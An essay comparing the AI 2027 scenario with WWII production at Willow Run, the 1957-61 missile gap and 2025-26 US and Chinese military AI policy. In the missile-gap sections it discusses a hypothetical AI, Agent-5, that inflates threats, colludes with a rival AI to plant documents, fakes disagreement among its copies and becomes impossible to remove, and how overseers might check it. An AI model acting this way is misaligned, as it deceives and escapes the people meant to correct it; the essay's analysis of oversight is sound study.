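Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI schemed against them. Companies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need them. A company has to attract workers, and a state that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has to keep the support of enough of them. As AI takes over the work, companies and states need people less, and people's votes and wages give them less influence.

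This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it, because a company that insists on human managers loses business to one that lets an AI decide faster and more cheaply. Officials in AI 2027 who avoid Agent-5 fall behind their colleagues in much the same way. The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that make their money without workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that taxes those companies has less reason to listen to anyone else. People may be richer at each step than before, so it is hard to say when they should have stopped.

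Binder makes a similar argument about states. Rulers who live on oil revenue can often ignore their citizens, and he fears that full automation could put every government in that position. Strong institutions may protect against this, since Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to run its hospitals, police its streets and defend the country, while a fully automated state would not need people for any of these jobs.

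Plan A is meant to prevent this by spreading advanced AI among many companies and countries and making them publish how they train it. But its citizens would depend on a dividend that their governments could in principle reduce, and 92% of Americans would have no job, so they couldn't strike. They would have to rely almost entirely on voting for the influence over government that they now get from voting, paying taxes and working.

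Something similar happens in AI 2027. By late 2029 most people in the race ending either live on a generous basic income or go through the motions of their old jobs, with "leaders still leading, managers still managing". They know they couldn't resist Consensus-1 if it turned on them. The AI's deception explains why it is hostile, but people could have become just as dependent on an honest AI.

Ordinary competition explains the handover of weapons less well. A government without a dangerous rival might still gradually hand its army over to an AI, to save money or because it could no longer find recruits. A ruler who feared his own people would have a stronger motive, since soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, while robots would refuse only if the AI controlling them did.

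## American war production, 1940–1945

During the Second World War, the United States converted much of its industry from consumer goods to weapons within a few years, setting aside many of its own rules to do so. AI 2027 models its robot build-up on this conversion, "except faster because superintelligences are directing and managing the whole process". In a note, the AI Futures Project estimates that the build-up would be about five times as fast, but says it is very uncertain. The wartime record can be used to check that estimate and to see what happened to the people and agencies that ran the factories after the emergency ended.

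### What the emergency changed

In May 1940, as Germany overran France, President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 military aircraft. American companies made about 13,000 aircraft that year, fewer than half of them military, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces' official history. Before the war, skilled mechanics had built each plane from the floor up, and an order for fifty planes was considered large.

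The government first changed its contracting rules and financing. From July 1940 the army could negotiate contracts instead of taking the lowest bid, and could promise a manufacturer its costs plus a fixed fee. In August the government created the Defense Plant Corporation, which paid for new factories, owned them and leased them to private firms. Many firms would not have built the factories themselves because they feared the buildings would be useless after the war. After Pearl Harbor, the First War Powers Act let the President waive most of the remaining rules on contracts.

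*The Production Record* recounts that, despite generous terms, many small companies well into 1941 preferred to keep their normal civilian trade rather than risk making munitions. Many of the plants that could convert most easily supplied the car industry, and they continued to do so until the government cut back car production. In January 1942 Roosevelt created the War Production Board, which could decide who received scarce materials such as steel and copper, and could forbid whole classes of goods. Americans had built more than three million cars in 1941, but civilian car production stopped in February 1942. In April the board prohibited all nonessential construction.

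In 1940 and 1941, the United States feared a war it had not yet entered. Those years match AI 2027 more closely than 1943 does, because the scenario's zones open without any fighting. Fear was enough to loosen contracts and start new factories in those two years, but most car plants kept making cars. The scenario's planners would have an easier task in one respect, because robots promise more profit than cars and investors would switch without being ordered to. But a government that wanted missiles instead of robots might still have to compel firms to make them, as Washington did in 1942.

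The war also added many rules. Firms that no longer had to bid for contracts now needed permission to buy metal or put up a building, and the government controlled their prices. The War Production Board was a central planner that restricted factories, whereas in AI 2027's zones the AI is the central planner and the government waives rules that might restrict it.

### Willow Run

Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, uses Willow Run as an example of wartime speed. Ford made the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined heavy bomber, at this plant near Detroit. Three years after the government's request, he writes, the plant was producing a bomber an hour. Alexander attributes this to almost unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing capacity to build and staff factories.

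According to *Chronology*, a timeline of the Willow Run plant and its workers' housing, the army sent Ford a letter of intent on 21 February 1941. Ford broke ground on 18 April and completed its first B-24 on 10 September 1942. Willow Run was a new factory on farmland, so it shows how fast a carmaker could build a plant and learn to make aircraft, but it is weaker evidence about converting an existing car plant.

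Output was very low for months. The totals below come mainly from History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*. The figures for 1942 and January 1943 come from SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*, a popular article and a weaker source.

| Period | Complete bombers | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| September–December 1942 | 56 | 14 |
| January 1943 | 37 | 37 |
| All of 1943 | 1,259 | 105 |
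| January 1944–June 1945 | 5,467 | 304 |
| Best month, 1944 | 428 | 428 |

Ford also shipped 1,893 bombers as kits for other companies to assemble. Even so, the plant built only 37 complete bombers in January 1943, which was few for a plant that employed about 37,000 people a month later.

Ford could not keep its workers at the Willow Run bomber plant. According to the Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943), Edsel Ford, the company's president, told visiting senators that more than 10,000 had left since the previous summer, half of them for the armed forces. The plant was nearly an hour's drive from Detroit, the government was rationing petrol and tyres, and there was little housing nearby. In August 1942 the state police evicted workers who were camping near the plant in crowded, unsanitary conditions. Federal officials had announced a permanent town of 6,000 homes in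 May, reduced it to 2,500 in August, and settled for temporary buildings in October. The first dormitories opened in February 1943, five months after the plant built its first bomber, and the first family apartments opened in August. The scenario's zones, which may be in deserts and draw workers by bus, could easily have the same difficulty keeping workers.

The other main problem was changes to the bomber's design. Ford had laid out the plant like a car factory, with expensive tools made for one fixed design, but the army kept asking for changes as crews learned what they needed in combat. The aircraft industry eventually settled on building standard models and altering them afterwards. The army opened 28 modification centres during the war, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Ford started production later than most other aircraft makers and, according to *The Production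 Record*, needed more help from them than it had expected. That counts against Alexander's last explanation, since Ford's hardest problems were staffing the factory and adapting car-making methods.

By March 1944 Ford's bomber plant was finishing a B-24 every 63 minutes. The figure is a little misleading, because a plant running day and night at that pace would have made about 700 a month. The plant's record was 428, almost exactly what two nine-hour shifts a day for 25 days would produce. Charles E. Wilson, a vice chairman of the War Production Board, had promised 500 a month "by the time the next snow flies", according to Time, but the plant never reached that number. By June 1944 it had a third fewer workers than when its workforce peaked a year earlier, yet it was making several times as many bombers, partly because Ford had moved some of the work to other factories.

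### Five times faster

Willow Run took about 37 months to go from the letter of intent to producing a bomber an hour. Under AI 2027's rule, a superintelligence would need a fifth of that time, or a little over seven months. In the race ending, production reaches a million robots a month about six months after the zones open, which is slightly faster than the rule implies. Alexander suggests a smaller speedup, from three years for the bureaucrats of the 1940s to one year for a superintelligence.

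Roughly half of the 37 months came after Ford finished its first bomber. Ford spent that time finding and training workers, reorganising production and absorbing design changes, all of which a superintelligent manager might have done much faster. *The Production Record* cites a study which found that the time companies needed to expand their management was one of the main limits on the aircraft programme. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later, and had only a few experienced people to build on. An AI that can talk to every worker and supplier at once would not have this shortage.

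If such an AI had eliminated the second half, Willow Run would have reached full output on the day of its first bomber. The 19 months before that would remain, so the project would have been only about twice as fast. To be five times as fast, the AI would also have had to build and equip the largest factory in the country in seven months. Modern builders have come close. Denain and Rivière mention that Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months, though Tesla already made those cars elsewhere. Eight months of construction and a few more to reach full production come to about a year, which is Alexander's figure. Six months seems to require that almost nothing go wrong in many factories at once, with products nobody has made before.

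The AI Futures Project supports its guess with a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest datacentres in about a tenth of the usual time. The forecasters say they take this with a "massive grain of salt", and a datacentre is easier to build quickly than a factory for a new machine. Its builders fill it with finished computers from other firms, while the factory needs tools that may not exist yet. Before the war, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the army surveyed which plants could make what, but the surveys gave no real assurance that the plants could deliver, since any firm making an unfamiliar and complicated item faced serious problems with tooling. The most promising remedy was the "educational order", a small contract that let a firm learn by making a few. Agent-5 could replace some of this learning with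 simulation, but its designs are generations ahead of anything its suppliers have made.

The weight of military aircraft that American factories produced rose 45-fold between 1940 and 1944, doubling about every nine months. The AI Futures Project puts the doubling time of an independent zone economy at about a year. The faster wartime rate doesn't show that the scenario is cautious, because the aircraft industry drew metal, machine tools and sixteen times as many workers from an economy that already had them, and it made bombers, which do not build more bomber plants. The zones put most of their capacity into building more factories, and wartime production is little guide to how fast they would grow that way.

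Synthetic rubber may be a better guide to an industry that barely exists yet. Denain and Rivière calculate that American output grew about 4.65-fold a year once the war cut off natural rubber, compared with 2.8-fold for fighter planes. Building the industry still took four years, even though the government spent as much as it usefully could. At five times that speed, it would have taken nearly ten months.

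### Who could overrule the managers

Several institutions shared control of the Willow Run bomber factory. Ford managed the work, but it had sold the factory to the government and leased it back. The army ordered and inspected the bombers, the War Production Board controlled the materials, and Congress approved the funding. In AI 2027's special economic zones, by contrast, Agent-5 runs production and also advises the generals who receive the weapons.

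In March 1941, nine months before Pearl Harbor, the Senate set up a committee under Harry Truman to investigate waste in the defence programme. In February 1943 Truman announced an inquiry into Willow Run and a Curtiss-Wright aircraft plant because there was "virtually no production" at either, according to the Evening Post's *Plane Production at New U.S. Plants* (1943). Edsel Ford and his team blamed the trouble on design changes, but Truman was unimpressed and wanted finished bombers, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by The Henry Ford museum. In April Ford agreed to move some of the work to other manufacturers.

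In August the Army Air Forces confronted Ford about its missed schedules, and in September the command that bought their aircraft suggested that the government take over the factory. The same month, union leaders representing 35,000 of the plant's workers called it "one of the outstanding failures of this war" in a letter quoted in *Running Of Ford Bomber Plant*. The government had already taken over an aircraft factory in California in June 1941, when soldiers occupied it to end a strike.

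Production rose before the government had to decide on a takeover. But a takeover was a real possibility, because other companies knew how to build the B-24. Consolidated, which had designed it, was making it in San Diego and Fort Worth, and Douglas was assembling it in Tulsa. If the American generals in AI 2027 lost patience with Agent-5, they would have no comparable replacement, since every AI able to run the zones is either a copy of Agent-5 or on its side.

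Truman could also judge the plant by counting the bombers on the runway. Faulty work was harder to detect. Time's *Truman v. a Giant* reported that the committee's 1943 report on aircraft production criticized Curtiss-Wright most harshly. The committee had found that the company's engine plant in Ohio was falsifying tests and delivering defective engines, which army inspectors had let through. The senators learned this from people who worked at the plant and knew what a sound engine looked like. In AI 2027, few workers in the zones understand what they are building, so they could hardly warn a committee about defects.

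Ford also had no say over where the finished bombers went. Army crews collected them at Willow Run and flew them away. The government gave private managers a great deal of authority over factories and freed them from many contracting rules, but it kept command of the weapons. Willow Run therefore supports the first part of the scenario, in which a frightened government quickly reorganizes factories and changes rules, but not the idea of a manager that nobody can remove, because Ford never had the means to resist removal.

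### Giving the powers back

Congress wrote time limits into the emergency laws. The First War Powers Act was to lapse six months after the war. The Second, passed in March 1942 to strengthen the government's control of materials, was to expire at the end of 1944. Congress could end either act sooner by a resolution that needed no presidential signature. It renewed the Second Act during the war, but each renewal required a vote. Legislators also began to plan for peace early. The Truman Committee's *Outlines of Problems of Conversion from War Production* appeared in 1943, before Willow Run reached its peak.

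The plant completed its last bomber on 28 June 1945. Ford had the first option to buy the plant but declined, and a new company, Kaiser-Frazer, took it over to make cars. The War Production Board lifted most of its controls within months of Japan's surrender and closed in November. Many of its officials were executives on leave from private companies, with jobs to return to.

Some emergency measures outlasted the war. Federal rent control continued for years, and in 1948 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress's war powers still allowed it because the war had helped cause the housing shortage. The government kept the bomber plant in Fort Worth, where Lockheed Martin now builds F-35 fighters. In 1950, during the Korean War, Congress restored much of the government's control over materials through the Defense Production Act, which the President uses in the slowdown ending to close OpenBrain's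 rivals.

Peace made converting factories back to civilian production much easier than it would be in AI 2027. Victory clearly ended the emergency, and the government, the only buyer of heavy bombers, no longer needed them. Owners and workers had good reasons to convert back because Americans had gone more than three years without new cars and were eager to buy them. An arms race has no such clear end, and robots are as useful in peacetime as in war, so the scenario's zones multiply after the treaty of 2029. Washington could close Willow Run by ordering no more bombers, but to remove Agent-5 it would have to find people who could run the new factories, and by late 2028 only Agent-5 understands the designs.

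## The missile gap, 1957–1961

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. In February 1960 American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 launchers by the middle of 1961, but they had four. The US Air Force, whose budget depended partly on the Soviet threat, usually gave the highest forecasts. The case resembles Agent-5's warning about Chinese weapons, in which an adviser with a stake in the answer describes a secret arsenal that almost nobody else can inspect.

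### Sputnik and the first forecasts

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Ryan and Keeley write in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that Sputnik did not surprise the American government, but neither the press nor the public believed President Eisenhower when he explained on 9 October why he wasn't worried.

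A panel under H. Rowan Gaither was already studying how to protect Americans from nuclear attack. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the study began with a question about fallout shelters and grew into a review of all American defence, with help from more than ninety people. Gaither told Eisenhower on 4 November that the country's active defences were almost insignificant. The panel's report, *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), recommended increasing the first American ICBM force from 80 missiles to 600. The report was secret, but newspapers soon learned of its alarming conclusions.

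The most extreme official forecast came in December, when American estimators thought the Soviet Union might have 500 operational ICBMs as early as mid-1960. They had no direct evidence that it was mass-producing or deploying any. In August 1958, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (Office of the Historian) explained in a footnote that the estimators had selected the figures of 100 and 500 missiles "arbitrarily", to measure Soviet industrial capacity rather than Soviet leaders' intentions. A politician who heard only the number 500 would probably have taken it for a prediction.

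The estimators then scaled back their forecasts in small steps. In May 1958 they pushed back their forecast for the first Soviet missiles by about six months because the Russians were testing fewer than expected, and in November they allowed three years instead of two for the build-up to 500, according to the CIA's *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959). Soviet Premier Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the opposite conclusion by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. The CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the agency.

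From February 1960 the estimators forecast the number of launchers, a better measure of how many missiles the Soviet Union could fire at once. The table gives successive forecasts for mid-1961, mostly from Parkinson and Potter. The August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 figures from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

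| Date of estimate | Main forecast or CIA view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 10–25 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In February 1960 the Air Force's estimate for mid-1961 fell within the range that the other agencies accepted. It disagreed about later years, expecting 640 launchers by mid-1963 when the main forecast was 350 to 450. The Soviet Union had 91. The Air Force, which had a stake in the forecast, therefore made the error worse, but analysts with no such stake would have been badly wrong about 1961 even without its influence.

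American analysts' main mistake was to assume that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile it kept testing, the SS-6. It flew well but was enormous, and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. In about 1958, Soviet leaders seem to have decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller missile.

### Advisers with something to gain

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. It is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake, because people can sincerely believe a figure that also suits them. The Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, argued that the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority, not just a force that could deter attack. When nobody could find the missiles, the Air Force concluded that American spying had missed them.

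The CIA's analysts gave more weight to the lack of evidence. They asked American contractors what deploying missiles involved, and calculated that a force of 500 might need as many as 500,000 construction workers. Nobody had seen signs of anything so large. But the analysts knew that American spy planes had not covered much of the Soviet Union, so they didn't conclude that there were no missiles. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief objected that setting aside negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation", according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*.

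The Air Force had also briefed the heads of the other agencies from its own list of suspected launch sites, without giving their missile specialists the supporting data. Colonel Earl McFarland, an Air Force officer who chaired the specialists' committee, demanded the data in writing. His committee's working group then examined about 95 locations and could confirm only one, the test range everybody already knew about.

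The Army's and Navy's estimates were closest to the truth, but both services had a stake in a low count because they competed with the Air Force for money, and a small Soviet missile force weakened the Air Force's claim to a larger share. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The footnotes still made the estimate more useful, because readers could see that forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700 launchers and ask why.

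Politicians could also choose whichever forecast they preferred. Eisenhower's defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified in 1959 that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the estimators now considered what the Soviet Union intended to do instead of what it could do. At a Senate hearing a week later, Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the government had changed its "yardstick". CIA director Allen Dulles answered that his analysts had better evidence, but he could not make them sound certain, and the senators remained sceptical.

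John Kennedy, one of several senators who had supported the Air Force's criticism of Eisenhower, used the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. He was wrong about the gap, but the official forecast on election day was still about 150 Soviet launchers. Eisenhower's calm was more justified, but he had no photographs to prove it. In May, the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane sent to look for the missiles, which ended U-2 flights over the country.

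### What the United States built

Congress voted three times in 1961 to increase the defence budget. *Promise and Power*, Shapley's biography of Kennedy's defence secretary Robert McNamara, calls the expansion from 1961 to 1964 the largest in American peacetime history. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 54 larger Titans, and 41 submarines carrying 656 missiles.

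The false forecasts explain only part of this expansion. A month before the highest forecast appeared, the Gaither panel had already asked for 600 ICBMs, and the expansion continued for years after September 1961, when the government knew that the Soviet Union had at most 25 launchers. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, concluded in the agency's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The CIA had an interest in that conclusion, but the dates support it. Stoertz blamed the shock of Soviet successes in rocketry and the habit of comparing forecast Soviet missiles with planned American ones.

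McNamara explained the buildup in a September 1967 speech, published as *Mutual Deterrence*. He said the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs in 1961, but it had the industry to build many, and American planners had to prepare for the worst plausible case. He added that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. The false belief that the Soviet Union already had a large missile force had given way to fear that it might build one. Domestic politics also favored more missiles, since Kennedy had promised to close the gap and Congress was eager to fund them.

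If the American generals in AI 2027 discovered that Agent-5 had exaggerated, they might therefore keep building. China would still have an advanced AI and large factories, and the generals could make McNamara's argument about what China might do next.

### How a false warning comes true

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that one state's defensive measures are most likely to drive others to arm when attack is easier than defence and defensive weapons look like offensive ones. A state that wants only safety then has to buy what an aggressor would buy, and in a crisis it has reason to use those weapons first. He thought a peaceful state could protect itself without frightening its neighbours if defence was easier and defensive weapons looked different.

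In 1961, the superpowers were near the dangerous end of this scale. American analysts feared that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on their unprotected bases. Soviet launchers were just as exposed, and there were very few of them. Silos and submarines made American weapons harder to destroy, so the United States had less need to fire first. But Soviet officers could also see a thousand new American missiles as a means of destroying Soviet missiles.

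In June 1967 McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that even missile defences were destabilising, according to the National Security Archive (2021). In a speech that September, he said that if America built a heavy defence, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel it out. He called this an "action-reaction phenomenon".

American estimators had expected something similar, writing in August 1960 that Soviet planning after 1961 would depend substantially on what the United States built. In June 1961 the Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 1,450 ICBM launchers by mid-1966. It had far fewer in 1966, but it reached roughly that number at the start of the 1970s and overtook the United States. During the 1960s the estimators made the opposite mistake, failing to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force,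 according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*.

This doesn't prove that the American build-up caused the Soviet one. Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the West, said in 1961 that his country would eventually have many missiles because its whole economy served that effort. Still, the Soviet Union now had more than a thousand American ICBMs to match. Someone who saw only the 1970s totals might have thought that the Air Force had been right but early. Agent-5 could benefit from the same confusion, since Chinese weapons built in response to American ones would seem to confirm its original warning.

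### What corrected the error

A satellite in the secret Corona programme returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and another photographed an ICBM site in December. By the summer of 1961 analysts had identified two launch complexes and could rule out many suspected sites. Penkovskiy had meanwhile told his British and American handlers that the gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev was trying to appear to have a large force.

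The analysts also pieced together that a missile had exploded on the test range in October 1960, killing or injuring hundreds of people. It was a new type, which suggested that the Soviet Union was already moving on from the SS-6. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to 10 to 25 and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, a range that included the eventual figure of 91.

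Photographs settled the argument over the missile gap partly because so many people had already taken part in it. The Army and Navy had kept putting forward a low forecast, and the CIA had worked out what a large missile programme should look like from above. According to Military Wiki, a weaker source, McNamara and his deputy, who had believed in the gap, examined satellite pictures themselves in early 1961. The Air Force, which had the most at stake, still disagreed in September and put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers, but the other agencies could overrule it.

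### When one AI does every job

In AI 2027, Agent-5 analyses intelligence, advises the leaders and designs the weapons. A sceptical general could still look at satellite photographs of China himself. But the missiles of 1961 needed large launch sites, while small drones fit in ordinary warehouses, and a plan for an AI-assisted first strike is mostly software. People could probably count Chinese factories, but they would find it much harder to judge what their products could do. This is because the CIA's analysts had learned what to look for from American missile builders, and in 2028 Agent-5 designs America's weapons.

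The Army, Navy and Air Force would remain competitors in name and still want different budgets, but if each consulted its own copies of Agent-5, those copies would share an aim that none of the services had. The copies might even disagree about small matters to look independent. Officials could still have doubts, but Eisenhower's experience suggests that they would persuade few people without evidence.

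A human spy might be the hardest check for Agent-5 to remove. Penkovskiy could photograph secret manuals and journals because Soviet officers wrote them for other officers to read. But in 2028 few people in Beijing may understand what DeepCent-2 is designing. DeepCent-2 could also plant documents that support Agent-5's story, because the two AIs have agreed to help each other, whereas Khrushchev's boasts helped the US Air Force by accident.

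A sensible government might foresee all this and keep independent analysts, who wouldn't need to be cleverer than Agent-5. British analysts in the 1950s used much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but started from different assumptions, and they estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately. They did worse on medium-range missiles, so greater skill alone doesn't explain the difference. In 2028 human analysts couldn't read everything Agent-5 reads, but they could test one claim against a sample of photographs and intercepted messages. People would have to choose the sample, and the originals would have to come from systems Agent-5 couldn't alter.

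The government could also ask a rival company's AI. Kokotajlo objects that no AI in the race ending is loyal, but the Army and Navy were useful critics because they gained when the Air Force was wrong, whatever their other motives. A disloyal AI might expose Agent-5 for the same reason, though it might gain more by joining Agent-5, as DeepCent-2 does. The armed services had no such choice, because Congress would set their budgets whichever of them won the argument.

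Any second opinion would also have to arrive in time. American agencies took 45 months, until September 1961, to correct the forecast of December 1957, and the generals in AI 2027 believe they have only a few months. They could use that time to build defences that remain under human command, and refuse to take humans out of the loop until somebody other than Agent-5 had checked the warning.

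## Weapons, robots and exemptions in the United States and China since 2025

The United States and China are both buying military AI, speeding up industrial construction and relaxing some rules for AI companies. American officials usually cite competition with China as the reason, while Chinese officials talk more about growth and a shrinking workforce. As far as outsiders can tell, neither country had put an AI in charge of an army, a group of factories or a special economic zone by the end of 2026.

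### The American case for speed

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article critical of that claim, says the administration mainly wanted to remove regulatory barriers, fast-track AI infrastructure, discourage states from regulating AI, and buy more AI for the government, especially the Department of Defense. As in AI 2027, the same rivalry is used to justify both military procurement and exemption from rules.

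Winning has a milder meaning here than in the scenario. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said it meant that the world would run on American technology rather than Chinese. Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, called the idea of imminent human-level AI a distraction. A government that thinks this way mostly wants to sell chips and software abroad, and falling behind could mean losing sales without being defeated militarily. In the scenario, by contrast, Agent-5 warned about weapons that China might have within months.

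The Pentagon's reasoning is closer to the scenario's. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race that the faster side would win, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of imperfect alignment. He also set up a board that can waive the department's own requirements, but not laws, when they delay AI projects. One of the strategy's main projects is a network of AI agents to help officers with tasks ranging from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

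Hegseth was writing about systems far weaker than Agent-5, and by alignment he may have meant little more than reliability. But his comparison isn't limited to weak systems, so an official could repeat it about a much more capable one. In the planning network, officers make the decisions and can ignore the AI's recommendations or switch it off. Officials in AI 2027 can do the same with Agent-5 but rarely do.

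The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program has about $1 billion to buy small, cheap attack drones. Hegseth planned to receive tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. A rate of 300,000 a year would be 25,000 a month, compared with the million robots of all kinds that the special economic zones in AI 2027 produce each month.

Military operators flew the drones in the programme's first trials, so people still chose the targets and could call off an attack. Software can take over some of the flying and aiming when an enemy jams the radio link. Agent-5's kamikaze drones in AI 2027 remove the same vulnerability to jamming. There is a good military reason for each such improvement, and each leaves the pilot with a little less to do. A 2023 Pentagon directive allows weapons that select their own targets, provided that commanders and operators can exercise whatever level of human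 judgment over the use of force the Pentagon considers appropriate.

In January 2025, the American arms company Anduril announced that it would build a factory called Arsenal-1 near Columbus, Ohio, to make drones and other autonomous weapons. It promised to spend about $1 billion, make tens of thousands of weapons a year and create more than 4,000 jobs. With that many workers, the factory is less automated than the weapons it makes. Software helps to organise the work, but managers run the plant and the Pentagon decides what to buy. The workers could also stop production by leaving, as thousands of Ford's workers did at Willow Run.

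### Anthropic's two limits

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who may restrict the military's use of AI. The armed forces were already using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks. Hegseth's strategy called for contracts that permit any lawful use, but Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said he did not oppose such weapons in principle but that current models were too unreliable for them. Pentagon officials answered that they had no plans for either use, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

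On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure designed mainly for firms linked to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same night. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

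Neither side in this dispute doubted that the United States and China were rivals. Amodei has called for tighter controls on chip exports because he fears that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily, according to Transformer. He still wanted a person involved in each attack, so someone can believe in an arms race without supporting attacks that involve no human.

In AI 2027 an AI persuades reluctant generals to give it more freedom, whereas in 2026 the Pentagon demanded more freedom for an AI than its maker, Anthropic, thought safe. Competition between suppliers weakened Anthropic's position, because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. It also meant that the Pentagon didn't depend on any one company's AI, while the generals in the scenario have no alternative.

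### Land, permits and electricity

The nearest American equivalents of the scenario's zones are data centre sites. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, including those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to make federal land available for them. The Department of Energy chose sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Companies decide what to build and run there, but the government can refuse a lease and a judge can halt construction.

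This exemption is much narrower than the one Agent-5's zones receive. It shortens environmental reviews for data centres, whose purpose is publicly known. Faster permits could still matter later, because the government could also shorten reviews for robot factories.

Some politicians have proposed going further. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. Trump proposed building up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land during his election campaign, and supporters have since lobbied for cities with lighter regulation, where companies could test new drugs or nuclear reactors. Cruz's waivers would expire, whereas AI 2027 mentions no expiry dates for its zones. Under both proposals, people would apply for the exemption and run the project, so an AI would gain only the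 control they chose to delegate to it.

State governments can obstruct projects that Washington favours. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals, and a federal permit does little for a data centre without electricity. Most of Texas has its own grid, which gives the state unusual power over new projects. An AI that wanted a fully exempt zone would therefore have to win over state officials and power companies as well as the President. Fear of China may persuade those officials and companies less, because they are responsible for maintaining the electricity supply.

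### China's robots

China is well ahead of the United States in making and using robots. Chinese factories have installed more industrial robots in the past five years than all other countries combined, according to *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. The government now wants AI to control more of them. It listed "embodied AI", meaning AI that acts through a physical machine, as a target in its work report for 2025 and as a priority in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. A related policy aims to double the number of robots per factory worker by the end of the decade.

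The Chinese government has set up testing centres with local authorities in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Large training centres in several cities collect the data that startups need to teach robots to move. New state funds are to invest one trillion yuan, about €120 billion, over 20 years in robotics and other emerging technologies, and some local governments pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects. These measures give companies money, data and somewhere to experiment, whereas the scenario's zones mainly free them from rules.

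China created real special economic zones, starting in 1980 with Shenzhen and three other cities. To promote growth, they offered foreign investors lower taxes and freedoms that the rest of the planned economy did not have. Other regions later copied the zones because they made money. This history supports the view that a government may exempt a place from its ordinary rules without an arms race, though officials rather than an AI planned these zones.

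China made 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, about 46,000 a month, and 12,800 humanoids, according to MERICS. Most of the industrial robots are fixed machines that repeat one task. Chinese humanoids carry loads, sort parts or inspect products, usually in small trials. The founder of UBTech, the leading manufacturer, says they are half as efficient as people. Many of the robots that dance or kickbox in promotional videos follow a programmed routine or have a human operator. In the factories, AI at most operates a machine within a task that engineers have set. Managers decide what the factory makes and can turn the machine off.

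The price also helps explain why there are so few humanoids. A Chinese humanoid costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average, and a securities firm cited by MERICS calculates that it would have to cost about 160,000 to pay for itself within two years by replacing a worker paid 80,000 a year. That seems to assume that the robot works as well as a person. If it is half as efficient and works the same hours, it saves 40,000 yuan a year and takes 7.5 to 12.5 years to pay for itself. If it worked around the clock, it would take roughly two to three years, not counting repairs and electricity. Binder's calculation of six weeks is for a robot controlled by a far better AI.

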